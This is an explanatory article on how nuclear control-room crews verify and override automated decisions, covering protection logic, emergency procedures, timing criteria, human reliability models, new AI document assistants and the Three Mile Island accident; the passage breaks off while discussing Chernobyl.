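# Human oversight of automated decisions in nuclear control rooms

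## What does the crew do, and what does the plant do by itself?

Human oversight of automated decisions in nuclear control rooms means that licensed operators check what the plant's automatic equipment has done and correct it where necessary. Automation here means any machine that does work a person could do, from a 1970s relay circuit to a language model. Nuclear plants have always been heavily automated. A reactor shuts down without human action when measurements cross fixed limits, and emergency pumps start the same way. The operators then check the control panels to confirm that these actions happened. AI, meaning systems that learn from data, is new to the industry and so far plays a small part.

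The arrangement works when operators can check the machine's decisions with the evidence and time they have. Designers now want automation to diagnose problems, follow procedures and take on more of the control, and it is less clear how much of this a crew could check.

### Heat, cooling and the people on shift

A power reactor makes heat by fission. A neutron splits a uranium nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split more nuclei. In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, pumps drive water through the core at about 155 times atmospheric pressure, which keeps it from boiling. A tank partly full of steam, called the pressuriser, sets the pressure throughout this circuit. The hot water passes through thousands of thin tubes in the steam generators and boils a separate supply of water outside them, and the steam turns a turbine. Control rods absorb neutrons, and when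 they drop into the core, the chain reaction stops within seconds. This rapid shutdown is called a reactor trip.

After a trip inserts the control rods, the fuel still produces heat because the fragments of split nuclei are radioactive and continue to decay. This heat is 6 or 7 per cent of full power just after shutdown, a little over 1 per cent after an hour and about half a per cent after a day. For a large reactor that makes 3,800 megawatts of heat at full power, that means some 250 megawatts at first and roughly 20 a day later. Without water to cover it and carry this heat away, the fuel overheats and eventually melts. The heat usually goes to the steam generators, which auxiliary feedwater pumps keep supplied with water.

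US rules require at least two senior operators and two reactor operators on shift for a single running unit, all holding federal licences. At all times, one senior operator must be in the control room and one licensed operator must be at the controls. Typically, one reactor operator looks after the reactor and its safety systems while a second handles the turbine and feedwater. The unit supervisor, a senior operator, directs them and reads the procedures, and a shift manager runs the whole station. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, US plants added a shift technical advisor, who has engineering training and watches the overall state of the plant without touching the controls. Field operators in the plant buildings work valves and breakers by hand when the control room crew cannot operate them remotely.

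### Controllers, protection and procedures

At the lowest layer of automation, controllers hold levels, pressures and temperatures steady. In the pressuriser, for example, electric heaters raise the pressure and a water spray lowers it. If the spray is not enough, relief valves open on a signal from the pressure instruments, early enough to avoid a reactor trip, according to the *Westinghouse Technology Manual*, a training text from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). As a backup, safety valves that are lifted by the pressure itself, and so need no signal, keep the circuit below 2,750 pounds per square inch (psi), 10 per cent over its design pressure.

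An automatic controller depends on its sensor. At the South Texas Project, a two-reactor station, an automatic valve keeps the auxiliary feedwater to each steam generator between 550 and 675 gallons a minute. Bowman (2007), writing for the operating company in *Response to NRC Request for Additional Information*, explained that if the flow meter fails and reads low, the valve opens to its upper limit regardless of the actual flow. The station's accident analyses do not rely on this automatic control. Once the pumps have started, operators can take over the valve and adjust the flow by hand according to the water level in the steam generator.

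The second layer is the protection system, fixed logic that trips the reactor and starts safety systems when measurements pass set limits. Electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. The logic opens breakers that cut the magnets' current, and the rods fall. Several channels, each with its own sensor, measure each quantity, and the logic counts votes among them. The limits in the emergency procedure that Bowman sent to the NRC include these:

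- two of four channels showing pressuriser pressure at or below 1,870 psi, or at or above 2,380
- two of four showing neutron flux at or above 109 per cent of full power
- two of four showing water at or below 20 per cent of the instrument range in any one of the four steam generators
- fault warnings from both of the protection system's own logic trains.

Voting among several channels makes both missed events and false trips less likely. Suppose each channel has a 1 in 100 chance of missing a real event and the same chance of a false alarm, and that the channels fail independently. If either of two channels could trip the reactor on its own, the system would miss an event only if both failed, a chance of 1 in 10,000, but the chance of a false trip would rise to about 2 in 100. With two-out-of-four voting, one broken channel can neither trip the reactor nor prevent a trip. The system misses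 an event only if at least three channels fail, which has a probability of 4*p*³(1 − *p*) + *p*⁴ for a failure chance *p*, or about 4 in a million here. A false trip requires at least two false signals, a chance of about 6 in 10,000.

All of this depends on the sensors and layers failing independently. A calibration error shared by all four sensors defeats the vote. Engineers use "dependence" to mean how much one failure raises the likelihood of a second, supposedly separate one. Dependence can also exist between layers. The NRC manual's chapter on steam generator water level lists signals that the level-control instruments also supply to the protection system, so one faulty instrument can disturb a controller and disable a protection channel at the same time.

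The protection system does not diagnose anything. It compares measurements with limits, and nothing in that comparison separates a broken pipe from a stuck-open valve. Diagnosis falls to the crew, who work from written procedures, and procedures are where a third layer of automation is growing. On paper they have known weaknesses. Le Blanc, Oxstrand and Joe (2015), in *Requirements for Control Room Computer-Based Procedures for use in Hybrid Control Rooms*, mention the difficulty of moving within and between documents and the risk of missing a step after an interruption. A standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which they summarise, sorts the computerised replacements into three types:

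| Type | What the system does | What is left to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shows the procedure on a screen, with links between sections | Reads the instruments, judges each step, works the controls |
| 2 | Adds live plant data to the steps, evaluates their logic and shows the result; links to controls on a separate system | Judges the displayed result, works the controls |
| 3 | Adds controls inside the procedure and, on the operator's command, runs a predefined sequence of steps | Starts the sequence, watches it, interrupts it if necessary |

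The current edition of the standard, IEEE's *Recommended Practice for Human Factors Applications of Computerized Operating Procedure Systems* (2026), was approved in February 2026 and replaced one from 2022. French N4 reactors go further than some other plants, with a system that selects the procedure automatically. *Review of Computerized Procedure Guidelines for Nuclear Power Plant Control Rooms* (Gertman, Le Blanc and Boring, 2011) describes the experience with this system as successful.

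With paper procedures, crew members call out the state of the procedure and the actions it requires, and others repeat and confirm what they hear. Gertman and colleagues also point out that an operator who can see everything on one screen has less need to speak, so the crew may lose this second check.

Most control rooms combine old and new equipment. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Integration of Analog and Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2010), most of the world's plant instrumentation was then between 30 and more than 45 years old. Utilities have tended to replace it piece by piece, so a crew may read one step from a screen and carry out the next with a decades-old switch.

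### The first minutes after a trip

If pressuriser pressure falls and the reactor trips, alarms sound and the crew turns to procedure E-0, "Reactor Trip or Safety Injection". (Safety injection is the emergency pumping of borated water into the reactor circuit. The boron absorbs neutrons.) In the 1982 generic guideline of the same title, the procedure's stated purpose is to verify that the automatic protection systems responded properly, assess the plant and find the right recovery procedure. The 2005 South Texas version has nearly the same wording. Each page has two columns. The left column gives a check and the expected response, and the right column, headed "response not obtained", gives the action to take if the plant has responded differently.

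The first four steps at South Texas are immediate actions, which operators learn by heart.

In **step 1**, the operator confirms that the reactor has tripped by checking that the rod-bottom lights are lit, the trip breakers are open and neutron flux is falling. If the reactor has not tripped, the operator turns both manual trip switches. If that fails, the operator opens breakers further upstream to cut the power supply. If the reactor is still running, the crew moves to a separate procedure for a reactor that will not shut down. If any breakers stay closed, the supervisor sends someone to open them by hand, and the procedure gives the room number.

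In step 2, the crew checks that the turbine has shut down, because it would overcool the reactor if it kept drawing steam. The throttle valves should be closed and the generator breaker open. If they are not, the crew trips the turbine manually. If that fails, they stop the hydraulic pumps and run the turbine down by hand, and if that fails too, they close the main steam valves.

**Step 3** is to check that at least one emergency electrical supply is live. If none is, the operator starts a standby diesel generator. If that doesn't restore power, the crew goes to the procedure for a total loss of alternating current.

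In Step 4, the operator checks whether safety injection has started. If it has, the operator confirms that all three trains of equipment have actuated. If it has not, the crew starts it by hand if pressuriser pressure is at or below 1,857 psi, pressure in the containment building is 3 psi or more, or steam pressure in any steam generator has fallen to 735 psi. The supervisor can also order injection on judgement. Otherwise, the crew moves to a simpler procedure for an ordinary trip.

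After an injection, the crew stays in E-0. They go through the injection equipment using an addendum, and later steps narrow down the cause. Abnormal radiation in the steam lines points to a leaking steam generator tube, and abnormal radiation, pressure or water level in the containment to a leak from the reactor circuit. Each finding leads to its own recovery procedure.

Nuclear crews have verified automated decisions in this way for more than four decades. In the NRC's *Evaluation of Small-Break Loss-of-Coolant Accident Operator Guidelines* (1979), completed about seven months after the Three Mile Island accident, verification "includes performing the action manually if it did not occur automatically". The number of steps that operators must do at once has varied. In one plant's *Reactor Trip or Safety Injection* (1984), the first fourteen steps were immediate actions, compared with four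 at South Texas two decades later.

Verification, more strictly defined, is an operator's check that an automated decision or action is right, using evidence that does not come only from the system being checked. Step 1 meets this standard well because rod lights, breaker positions and neutron flux are different kinds of evidence, and together they would reveal a trip signal that went out but had no effect. Step 4 is weaker because the operator compares the same pressures with the same limits that the protection logic has just used. The operator can add a comparison across instruments. The 1979 guidelines instruct crews to check redundant channels for consistency and never to act on the pressuriser's water level alone.

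The South Texas correspondence contains an example of the same habit. NRC staff asked how operators would confirm that an auxiliary feedwater pump was delivering water if its flow meter was broken. Bowman answered that they would check the pump's running light, the valve position and the rising water level in the steam generator. The water level is the strongest evidence of the three because it shows the result the pump is meant to produce.

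The procedure's first steps are good at catching automation that failed to act. It deliberately takes longer to catch automation that acted unnecessarily, because stopping injection during a real leak is far worse than injecting water that isn't needed. Under the 1979 guidelines, a crew could stop a spurious injection only if circuit pressure, pressuriser level and the margin to boiling were all within limits, at least one steam generator held enough water, and the containment showed no abnormal readings.

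### Levels, stages and a few definitions

Comparing a trip circuit with a procedure on a screen takes a common scale. The usual one comes from Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who devised it in 1978 in a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles. It runs from no help at all to a machine that leaves people out. In a lightly paraphrased modern form:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
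| 1 | Nothing; the human makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Allows the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if its own logic calls for it |
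| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the human |

A reactor trip is at level 7 because the logic acts by itself and the alarm panel lights up. A Type 3 procedure, which runs a sequence on command, is at about level 5, and a Type 2 procedure, which displays the branch to follow, is near level 4.

But a single number can't fully describe automation, because a machine may gather much of the information and take none of the actions. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore split the work into four stages, each with its own level of automation. The first stage is gathering information, as when an alarm system scans thousands of sensors. The second is analysing it, such as using temperature and pressure to calculate how close the coolant is to boiling. The third is deciding, which the N4 system does when it selects a procedure. The fourth is acting, as when a sequencer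 loads pumps onto a diesel generator in a set order. Researchers use "degree of automation" to mean a combined measure of how high the levels are and how far along the four stages the automation reaches. The protection system is highly automated at every stage, but only for a short list of decisions that engineers fixed in advance. Neither scheme specifies which level is right for a given task.

Three more terms concern the operator. Trust is an attitude towards the machine, while reliance is what the operator does with its output. An operator who doubts a display may follow it anyway because time is short. Automation bias is using a machine's output in place of one's own search for evidence, so that the machine's errors go unnoticed. An operator shows this bias if they see the safety injection lights come on and report that water is flowing without checking flow or level.

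### AI in US plants in late 2026

None of the equipment described so far learns from data. Systems that do have arrived quickly at US nuclear stations, but in the offices. *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes an October *IEEE Spectrum* article reporting that nearly all of the country's 94 reactors were offered AI tools during 2026 and most accepted. One prominent supplier, the Californian company Atomic Canyon, developed its Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) with three industry bodies and launched it across the fleet in August. Another, Nuclearn, counts more than 65 US partners.

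Atomic Canyon and Nuclearn both sell tools for working with documents. According to Atomic Canyon (2026), its NIVA tool answers plain-language questions with citations to the source records. NIVA also searches reports of past events at other plants by meaning as well as by keyword. Nuclearn's tools help staff file the paperwork that a station produces about every defect, from a cracked pavement to a reactor fault, or find out how someone solved the same problem before. A related Atomic Canyon product has been at the Diablo Canyon plant in California since late 2024. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*, it connects to a station's own procedures and maintenance history.

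*IEEE Spectrum* reports that both companies' language models work under human oversight and are kept well away from plant operations. Learning systems have controlled a reactor only in research experiments. Still, an assistant's answer can reach the control room indirectly, in a work order or a revised procedure, and its safety then depends on whether somebody opened the cited record. The developers appear aware of this risk. The title slide of *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026), presented at an NRC symposium in March, warned that every screenshot showed unverified output.

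Two announced products would be closer to the operators' work. Atomic Canyon is developing a troubleshooting guide for NIVA, with a pilot planned for late 2026. Nuclearn (2026) plans "AI-assisted operator decision support" that draws on data from GSE Solutions' simulators, which are used to train control room crews. Decision support for operators would reach the third of the four stages, whereas document search belongs to the first two, gathering and analysing.

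## How much can a crew check, and how much safety does the check add?

Nuclearn's planned decision support would give operators more machine output to check, on top of the verification steps they already perform. How much more they could take on depends on their verification capacity, which is the number and difficulty of automated decisions a crew can check in the time available. To check a decision, a crew needs time, some information from outside the machine, the knowledge to interpret that information, and the authority to act on the result.

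### What happens when one ingredient is missing

In a hypothetical case, an advisory system diagnoses a broken tube in steam generator B and recommends closing that generator's steam valve and stopping its feedwater. The broken tube is actually in generator A.

If the crew needs five minutes to compare the generators but the system will carry out its recommendation in one, they will find the error only after losing a healthy generator. Or suppose they have plenty of time but check the diagnosis by reading the radiation monitor on B's steam line. The system identified B as the damaged generator because that monitor has failed and reads high, so the check would wrongly confirm the diagnosis. The water levels would have been better evidence, because a broken tube lets reactor water into the generator that contains it and raises the level there.

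An operator could also look at the right levels and misinterpret them. For example, someone who does not know this effect may see the water rising in A and blame the feedwater controller. Finally, an operator may understand the problem in time but have no way to stop the sequence, or may need permission from a supervisor who is busy elsewhere.

A crew needs several things to check a decision, and having more of one does not make up for lacking another. For example, if the crew had an extra hour but the same broken monitor, it would still reach the wrong answer.

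### Time available and time required

Nuclear engineers have a well-developed method for analysing how much time operators have and how much they need, but they built it mainly for manual actions, not for checks on a machine's reasoning. The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) describes one version, for operators who leave the control room during a fire to work equipment by hand. The time available runs from the cue for an action until harm occurs if nobody acts. The time required consists of diagnosis time, when operators examine the evidence and decide what to do, and implementation time, when they fetch tools, walk to the equipment, do the work and check that it had the desired effect.

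The NRC calls an action feasible if people can complete it in the time available, and reliable if different crews can do so repeatedly under varying conditions. A crew that succeeds in one of three attempts has shown that the action is feasible, but not that it is reliable.

The NRC asked a panel of six experts how much extra time crews need to act reliably. In one of their cases, two field operators protected a cooling-water system from a fire, which took 24 minutes in a hypothetical demonstration. The experts added time for things a demonstration leaves out, such as water on the floor, radio trouble and differences between crews. Their totals ranged from 28 to 46 minutes. In a harder case, where the fire had already caused three valves to close, the demonstration took 32 minutes and the experts' totals ranged from 43 to 60. The panel decided that a plant should allow at least twice the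 demonstration time. That factor is a judgement about fires and work outside the control room, and a check at a screen may need a different one.

The NRC (2016) sets out a longer process for manual actions in general in chapter 18 of its Standard Review Plan, which its staff use to assess licence applications. The applicant first calculates how much time the operators have to act. Analysts then break the operators' task into parts, such as acknowledging an alarm, choosing a procedure or verifying that a valve is open, and estimate a time for each. A separate group tests the estimate by other methods, such as walking through the task at a mock-up. Finally, crews run the event in real time on a full simulator. Their average time must not exceed the estimate, and each crew's time plus a safety margin must fit within the time available.

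One acceptable time margin is the longest time a crew would need to recover from any single credible operator error. Suppose a plant can tolerate a wrongly closed valve for 20 minutes, and a crew takes 11 minutes to correct it: three to detect the problem, five to diagnose it, one to decide and two to reopen the valve. The action passes if recovering from the worst single error would add six minutes, for a total of 17, but fails if it would add ten, for a total of 21, even though a crew that made no mistakes would finish with nine minutes to spare. If the time available exceeds the time required by less than 30 minutes, the NRC's reviewers examine the action more closely and expect at least two methods of validation.

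If no manual strategy passes, the NRC advises applicants to consider automation. Designers automate such an action because people are too slow to perform it, so the crew is usually also too slow to check the decision before it takes effect. The crew can still check afterwards, as they do in procedure E-0.

### The 10- and 30-minute rules

Several countries expect automation to handle the first few minutes of an accident alone, which avoids arguing each case separately. Safety analyses of American boiling water reactors have traditionally used an older figure, assuming no operator action for ten minutes after a large pipe break. The usual figure in Europe is 30 minutes. The French utility EDF automates actions that must happen within 30 minutes and leaves later ones to operators. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Operating procedures and man-machine interface* describes this as a compromise between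 unwanted commands from automation and human errors, which are more frequent when time is short.

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) applies the rule to faults that the plant's design must cover. According to its guide for inspectors, *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), ONR counts the time from when the control room receives an indication that a safety system is needed. ONR's western European counterparts count from the event itself, which makes a difference if the instruments are slow to detect the fault.

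This example of the British calculation uses invented numbers. A fault occurs at minute 0 and the alarm sounds at minute 2. Analysts estimate that the crew will understand the problem and be ready to act by minute 14, but the safety case cannot rely on them before minute 32, 30 minutes after the alarm. The action takes six minutes, so the analysts assume completion at minute 38. If the safety system must be running by minute 45, the design passes with seven minutes to spare. If it must be running by minute 35, the designer has to automate the action, enlarge the plant's reserves or make a special case for relying on the crew earlier. If diagnosis takes longer than 30 minutes, the analysts use the longer time.

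The 30-minute rule is meant to make designers provide large enough safety systems. It assumes that people are most likely to err just after an event begins, when alarms are numerous and the situation is unclear. ONR acknowledges that the figure is not based on a systematic analysis of operators' response times. During the 30 minutes, operators may still start a safety system early or restore one that has failed. The period does not restart when new information arrives, so operators do not get another 30 minutes for a second decision later in the accident. ONR also reminds inspectors that available time is never the only influence on operators' performance and may not be the main one.

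The United States has no single number of this kind, although the NRC spent two decades considering one. In 1995, NRC staff proposed to settle the question by endorsing ANSI/ANS-58.8, an industry standard on how quickly operators can respond. Its 1994 edition gave criteria for deciding whether an operator could perform a safety action or a machine had to, according to the standards catalogue GlobalSpec. An NRC advisory committee objected that the standard's technical basis was not available for review. The agency closed the question in 2000 with no new requirements. NRC's *Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* explains that the staff thought better training, plant-specific simulators, symptom-based emergency procedures and risk studies of every plant had dealt with the concern.

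Some plants had meanwhile replaced automatic actions with operator actions. NRC's *Crediting of Operator Actions in Place of Automatic Actions* (1997) alerted the industry to a recent increase in such changes.

The standard's current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), covers how to calculate, validate and track time limits. The NRC accepts the 1994 edition's method of dividing up a task but warns that its time intervals may be inaccurate for digital control rooms, because they were validated with analogue controls.

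### How long does one reading take?

Timing data for screens are starting to appear. *ATIM* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents the "ACT-R-based Task Interface Model", which predicts how long people take to verify parameters on a digital control room display. ACT-R is a long-established computer model of human thought that represents a task as a sequence of seeing, thinking and moving.

Students and operators worked from a printed procedure. For each step they had to find the right system on a simulated display, look up a value, compare it with the procedure and respond with a mouse. The model predicts the time for a step, *T*, from three features of the screen:

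*T* = *K*ᵥ(1 + *I*)/*S* + *K*꜀*I* + *a* + *b* log₂(*D*/50 + 1) + *αI*/*S*

Here *S* is the target's share of the visible elements, so a target among 13 elements has *S* = 1/13. *I* is the fraction of element pairs with confusingly similar names, and *D* is the distance the cursor travels, in pixels. The first term represents visual search, the second represents telling similar items apart, and the terms with *a* and *b* represent movement. The last term adds time when a display is both crowded and confusing. Xiao and colleagues fitted the constants separately for students and operators, and for three classes of task.

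The published values give an estimate of about 12 seconds for an operator to complete a typical "hard" step. Search accounts for 0.8 seconds, the combination of crowding and similar names for 0.6, and moving the cursor about 800 pixels for 10.5. Moving a mouse that far takes about a second, so the movement term probably includes time that people spent reading and thinking. The total can still be useful, but the breakdown is probably not a reliable guide to redesigning a screen.

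Xiao and colleagues had data from 548 successful trials after removing 19 outliers. They fitted the model to 70 per cent of the trials and tested it on the rest. Its predictions for individual steps were wrong by 3.17 seconds on average. Their correlation with the observed times was 0.664, which means the model accounted for a little under half of the variation between steps. Some errors were much larger, and on one step operators took 25.5 seconds on average, against a prediction of 17.5. Xiao and colleagues suspect hesitation, repeated searching and rechecking, none of which the model represents. The model also leaves out time pressure and memory load, and all the data come from one simulated display. Because the analysis used only successful trials, it does not measure how often people reach the wrong answer.

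The results still give a rough idea of how long a check takes. If a recommendation rests on 20 readings that take 12 seconds each, the readings alone take four minutes, and the crew then has to consider what they mean together. If each reading takes three seconds longer than predicted, the readings alone take five minutes.

### When recommendations arrive faster than people can check them

Suppose a system makes *r* recommendations an hour and each takes *t* minutes to check. A crew with *n* people free to check them is overloaded when

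*r* × *t* > 60*n*.

Checking 20 recommendations an hour at four minutes each takes 80 minutes of work every hour, which is more than one person can do. Two people have 120 minutes between them, but they also have to run the plant. If each can spend only half the hour checking, they have 60 minutes, 20 fewer than they need.

A crew can answer too late even when its workload is under the limit, because recommendations rarely arrive at even intervals. Suppose 12 an hour arrive at random, and one operator with no other duties takes four minutes to check each. The operator is then busy for 48 minutes of each hour, or 80 per cent of the time. In standard queueing theory, the average wait before a check begins is *tρ*/(2(1 − *ρ*)), where *t* is the time per check and *ρ* is the busy fraction. Here the wait is eight minutes, so the average answer comes 12 minutes after the recommendation. If the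 crew must act within ten minutes, a typical check finishes too late, even though the operator is idle for 12 minutes of each hour. At six recommendations an hour, the average wait drops to about 80 seconds. Delays would be worse in an accident, because one fault can trigger many recommendations at once.

When a plant asks to run with a smaller crew, NRC reviewers look for the most demanding realistic scenarios, including side tasks, and check whether the minimum crew can still do everything correctly and on time. If the crew can only just manage, one further complication may be too much. Too little work is also a problem, because operators who mainly watch an automated plant may stop paying attention and then miss or delay a task.

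More automation does not reliably free up time for checking. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues compared two arrangements in a simulator, with participants acting as reactor operators in three-person crews. Under "management by consent", the automation waited for approval. Under "management by exception", it went ahead unless the operator intervened. Management by exception sometimes produced faster responses, but it did not consistently reduce workload. In some scenarios participants felt more time pressure, particularly on simpler tasks. A plausible reason is that they had to finish checking before the automation acted, instead of having it wait for their approval.

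### False indications

Extra time to check a decision is of little use to a crew if the displays are misleading. At Three Mile Island, a light showed that a relief valve had received the signal to close, but the valve was stuck open. An attacker could also mislead operators deliberately. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear facility, made the control room displays show normal operation.

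*Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant* (Adams, Murchison and Bruneau, 2019) tested how licensed operators cope with false instrument readings. A supervisor and a reactor operator spent three days on a full-scale simulator at Idaho National Laboratory, where they faced two kinds of coolant leak. In one, valves opened between the reactor circuit and a cooling system that cannot withstand its pressure. In the other, a relief valve stuck open, as at Three Mile Island. They faced each leak once with accurate readings and twice with some instruments falsely showing normal conditions. Unrelated faults in between made the leaks harder to anticipate.

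The core had enough cooling in every run. The false indications made no statistically significant difference to the operators' ratings of their own workload or performance. The two operators noticed that some readings did not fit the actions they had taken, and after one run they joked that it might be a cyber-attack. They also said that their job in an emergency was to follow the procedures and stabilise the plant, and that diagnosis came later. This probably helped them, because procedures based on symptoms can lead a crew to the right action before anyone knows which instrument is giving false readings.

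The study shows that two people with several sources of evidence can notice when some of them disagree, but not that operators can generally recognize false displays. If every source had shown the same false picture, the pair would have had no disagreement to notice. This was a pilot study with one crew, smaller than a normal one, and the plant's automatic safety systems also contributed to the good outcomes. The runs with true indications always came first, when the pair were still struggling to find the right panels, which makes it harder to compare them with the runs with false indications. After the first day, the pair also stopped trying to diagnose the faults and relied more on the procedures. Adams and colleagues did not report how many false readings the operators noticed or how long it took them.

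### The cost of dependence

If a machine and its checker fail independently, the chance that both fail is the product of their separate chances. The human reliability method THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction) provides a simple way to see what happens when their failures are not independent. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set it out in a 1983 NRC handbook to describe linked human tasks, such as closing two valves one after the other. An operator who forgets the first valve is more likely to forget the second.

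Let *N* be the probability that the checker fails when working independently. The table applies THERP's formulas to automation that is wrong 1 time in 1,000 and a checker with *N* = 0.01.

| Dependence | Checker's failure probability | With *N* = 0.01 | Wrong decisions that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | *N* | 0.01 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 | 0.06 | 6 in 100,000 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 | 0.15 | 1.5 in 10,000 |
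| High | (1 + *N*)/2 | 0.505 | 5 in 10,000 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |

An independent check cuts the errors that get through by a factor of 100. At moderate dependence the factor is between six and seven, and at high dependence it is only two.

Each formula can be read as a mixture of two cases, one in which the checker is certain to repeat the failure and one in which the checker works independently. Under moderate dependence, the first case occurs one time in seven, so training cannot bring the checker's failure probability below one in seven. If training cut *N* tenfold, to 0.001, an independent checker would fail a tenth as often, but a moderately dependent checker's failure probability would fall only from 0.151 to 0.144. Beyond a certain point, giving the operator a separate sensor is more useful than more practice on the same one.

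The formulas are an illustration, because Swain and Guttmann did not develop them for a human checking a machine. The fractions are conventions based on expert judgement. Analysts choose the level of dependence by considering how close two tasks are in time and place, how similar they are and who performs them. For control rooms, Swain and Guttmann suggest high dependence between a reactor operator and the senior operator who joins within the first minute or so. They suggest low to moderate dependence for the shift technical advisor's part in diagnosis, because the advisor arrives later and assesses the plant afresh.

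The value *N* = 0.01 is also rough. In its 1982 work on a time criterion, the NRC assumed that trained operators would fail about 1 time in 100 in the stressful early period and 1 time in 1,000 later, and that automatic safety controls would fail 1 time in 10,000. These were planning figures, and the agency thought its estimate of the value of more automation could be wrong by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction.

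Overload can reduce safety as much as dependence does. The lone operator with 80 minutes of checking to do every hour has to let a quarter of the recommendations through unchecked. Even if the remaining checks are fully independent, about 2.6 in every 10,000 recommendations are wrong and get through, nearly all of them in the unchecked quarter. That rate is worse than when every recommendation is checked with moderate dependence.

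### When each checker relies on the other

Shared sensors and automation bias are two sources of dependence. A third arises whenever two parties know they are checking the same thing, and adding people does not necessarily remove it.

People often put less effort into a shared task than into one they do alone, an effect psychologists call social loafing. In 2018, the psychologist Dietlind Cymek tested for it in people monitoring an automated process. Those who believed a partner was monitoring the same process checked it less often than those who worked alone, and two people together were no better than one at catching its failures.

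In 2023 Cymek and two colleagues asked 42 people to search images of circuit boards for defects and told half of them that a robot had already inspected the boards. The robot had marked most of the defects but missed five. People working alone found about 4.2 of those five on average, and people following the robot found about 3.3. Both groups took their time, searched nearly all of each board and rated their own effort as high. The people following the robot seem to have looked without paying full attention.

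The checkers' miss rate roughly doubled, from about 16 per cent to 34. THERP's formulas would raise 16 per cent to 28 for moderate dependence and 58 for high dependence, so the result lies between the two. Knowing that a machine had gone first was enough to make the check worse. Both groups were searching for the same five defects, so the difference cannot come from some defects being harder to see. However, one laboratory task with circuit boards cannot establish the right figure for a control room.

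In 2004, the political scientist Scott Sagan raised a similar concern about guards at nuclear sites. Adding guards can reduce security if each one assumes that somebody else is watching. A second checker can still be useful. In 1981, Kipling Williams, Stephen Harkins and Bibb Latané ran experiments in which people were told to cheer as loudly as they could. Each person made less noise in a group than alone, but the effect disappeared when people believed that the experimenters could measure their individual output. For a control room, this suggests giving each person a different instrument to read and recording both answers before the two compare them, which protects much better than having both look at the same screen and agree.

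### The cost of overruling a correct decision

The calculations so far include only the errors that a checker misses. A checker with authority to override the machine can also reverse correct decisions, which are far more common than wrong ones. Suppose a machine makes 100,000 decisions and 100 are wrong. At moderate dependence, the operators catch about 85 of the wrong ones. If they also reject 1 in 200 of the correct decisions, they reverse about 500 good ones. The check then improves safety only if letting a wrong decision stand does, on average, more than about six times as much harm as reversing a correct one.

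Letting operators reverse an automated action is often worthwhile when the reversal only delays a routine adjustment, but the balance may be very different when it stops emergency cooling. For safety systems, ONR limits what operators can do. They must be able to start a safety function that the automation has missed, but the design should prevent them from cancelling a correct safety action. During the first 30 minutes, they therefore cannot switch off or turn down a working safety system while the protection signal for it is still active.

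## In real accidents, were operators right to override the automation?

The British rule lets operators start a safety system but not cancel one that is working correctly. The American industry once trusted its operators more. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an NRC director testified that safety analysts had regarded the operator as "a force for good". They thought it was cautious to leave operators out of their calculations because they assumed operators could only improve matters. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) rejected that view, because the operators' actions had turned a minor fault into a major accident. The evidence from four later events is more mixed.

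### Two cases against the override

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island's second reactor, in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor circuit rose, and within about eight seconds the relief valve on the pressuriser had opened and the reactor had shut down, both automatically. The valve should have closed moments later, but it stuck open, and water drained from the circuit for 2 hours and 22 minutes. Two minutes into the accident, low pressure automatically started two injection pumps, which delivered about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. About two and a half minutes after that, an operator stopped one pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

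His reason was that the water level in the pressuriser was high and rising. Training had taught the crew never to let the pressuriser fill completely, because they need the steam at the top to control the pressure. A high level there normally also means that the rest of the circuit is full, but this was no longer true with a hole at the top of the pressuriser. As the pressure fell, water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed other water up into the pressuriser, so the level rose even though the reactor was losing water. The lamp for the relief valve also misled the crew, because it showed only that the power holding the valve open was off, not that the valve had closed.

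The crew had evidence against this view. The pressure was falling while the temperature held steady, which pointed to a leak. The pipe from the relief valve reached 285°F (141°C), and 200°F was the sign of an open valve in one procedure. But slight leakage had made readings of nearly 200°F normal at the plant, and the shift supervisor attributed the rest to heat left from the valve's brief opening. After about ten minutes an alarm indicated that water was collecting at the bottom of the containment, and after an hour the main coolant pumps began to shake because steam was passing through them. These signs appeared amid more than 100 alarms, and the alarm printer was running over two hours late.

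At Three Mile Island, the automatic injection of emergency cooling water was the correct response. The President's Commission concluded that if the crew had not interfered with it, the core would have escaped damage even with a relief valve stuck open. It also found that the crew had largely done what their training and confusing procedures led them to do.

Somebody closed a backup valve behind the relief valve at 6:22 a.m., but witnesses disagreed about why. An engineer from the reactor's manufacturer had asked about the backup valve on a conference call. One operator testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested closing it, but also that the crew had run out of other ideas. If the engineer's question or the supervisor's suggestion led to the closure, the idea came from someone who had not spent two hours believing the crew's first explanation.

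Chernobyl is a less clear-cut case than its reputation suggests. Unit 4 of the Soviet plant exploded on 26 April 1986 during a test of whether a slowing turbine could still power the cooling pumps. The crew had switched off the emergency cooling and blocked several automatic shutdown signals. Soviet experts told a conference in Vienna that summer that the operators had broken the rules, and an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found their account plausible.

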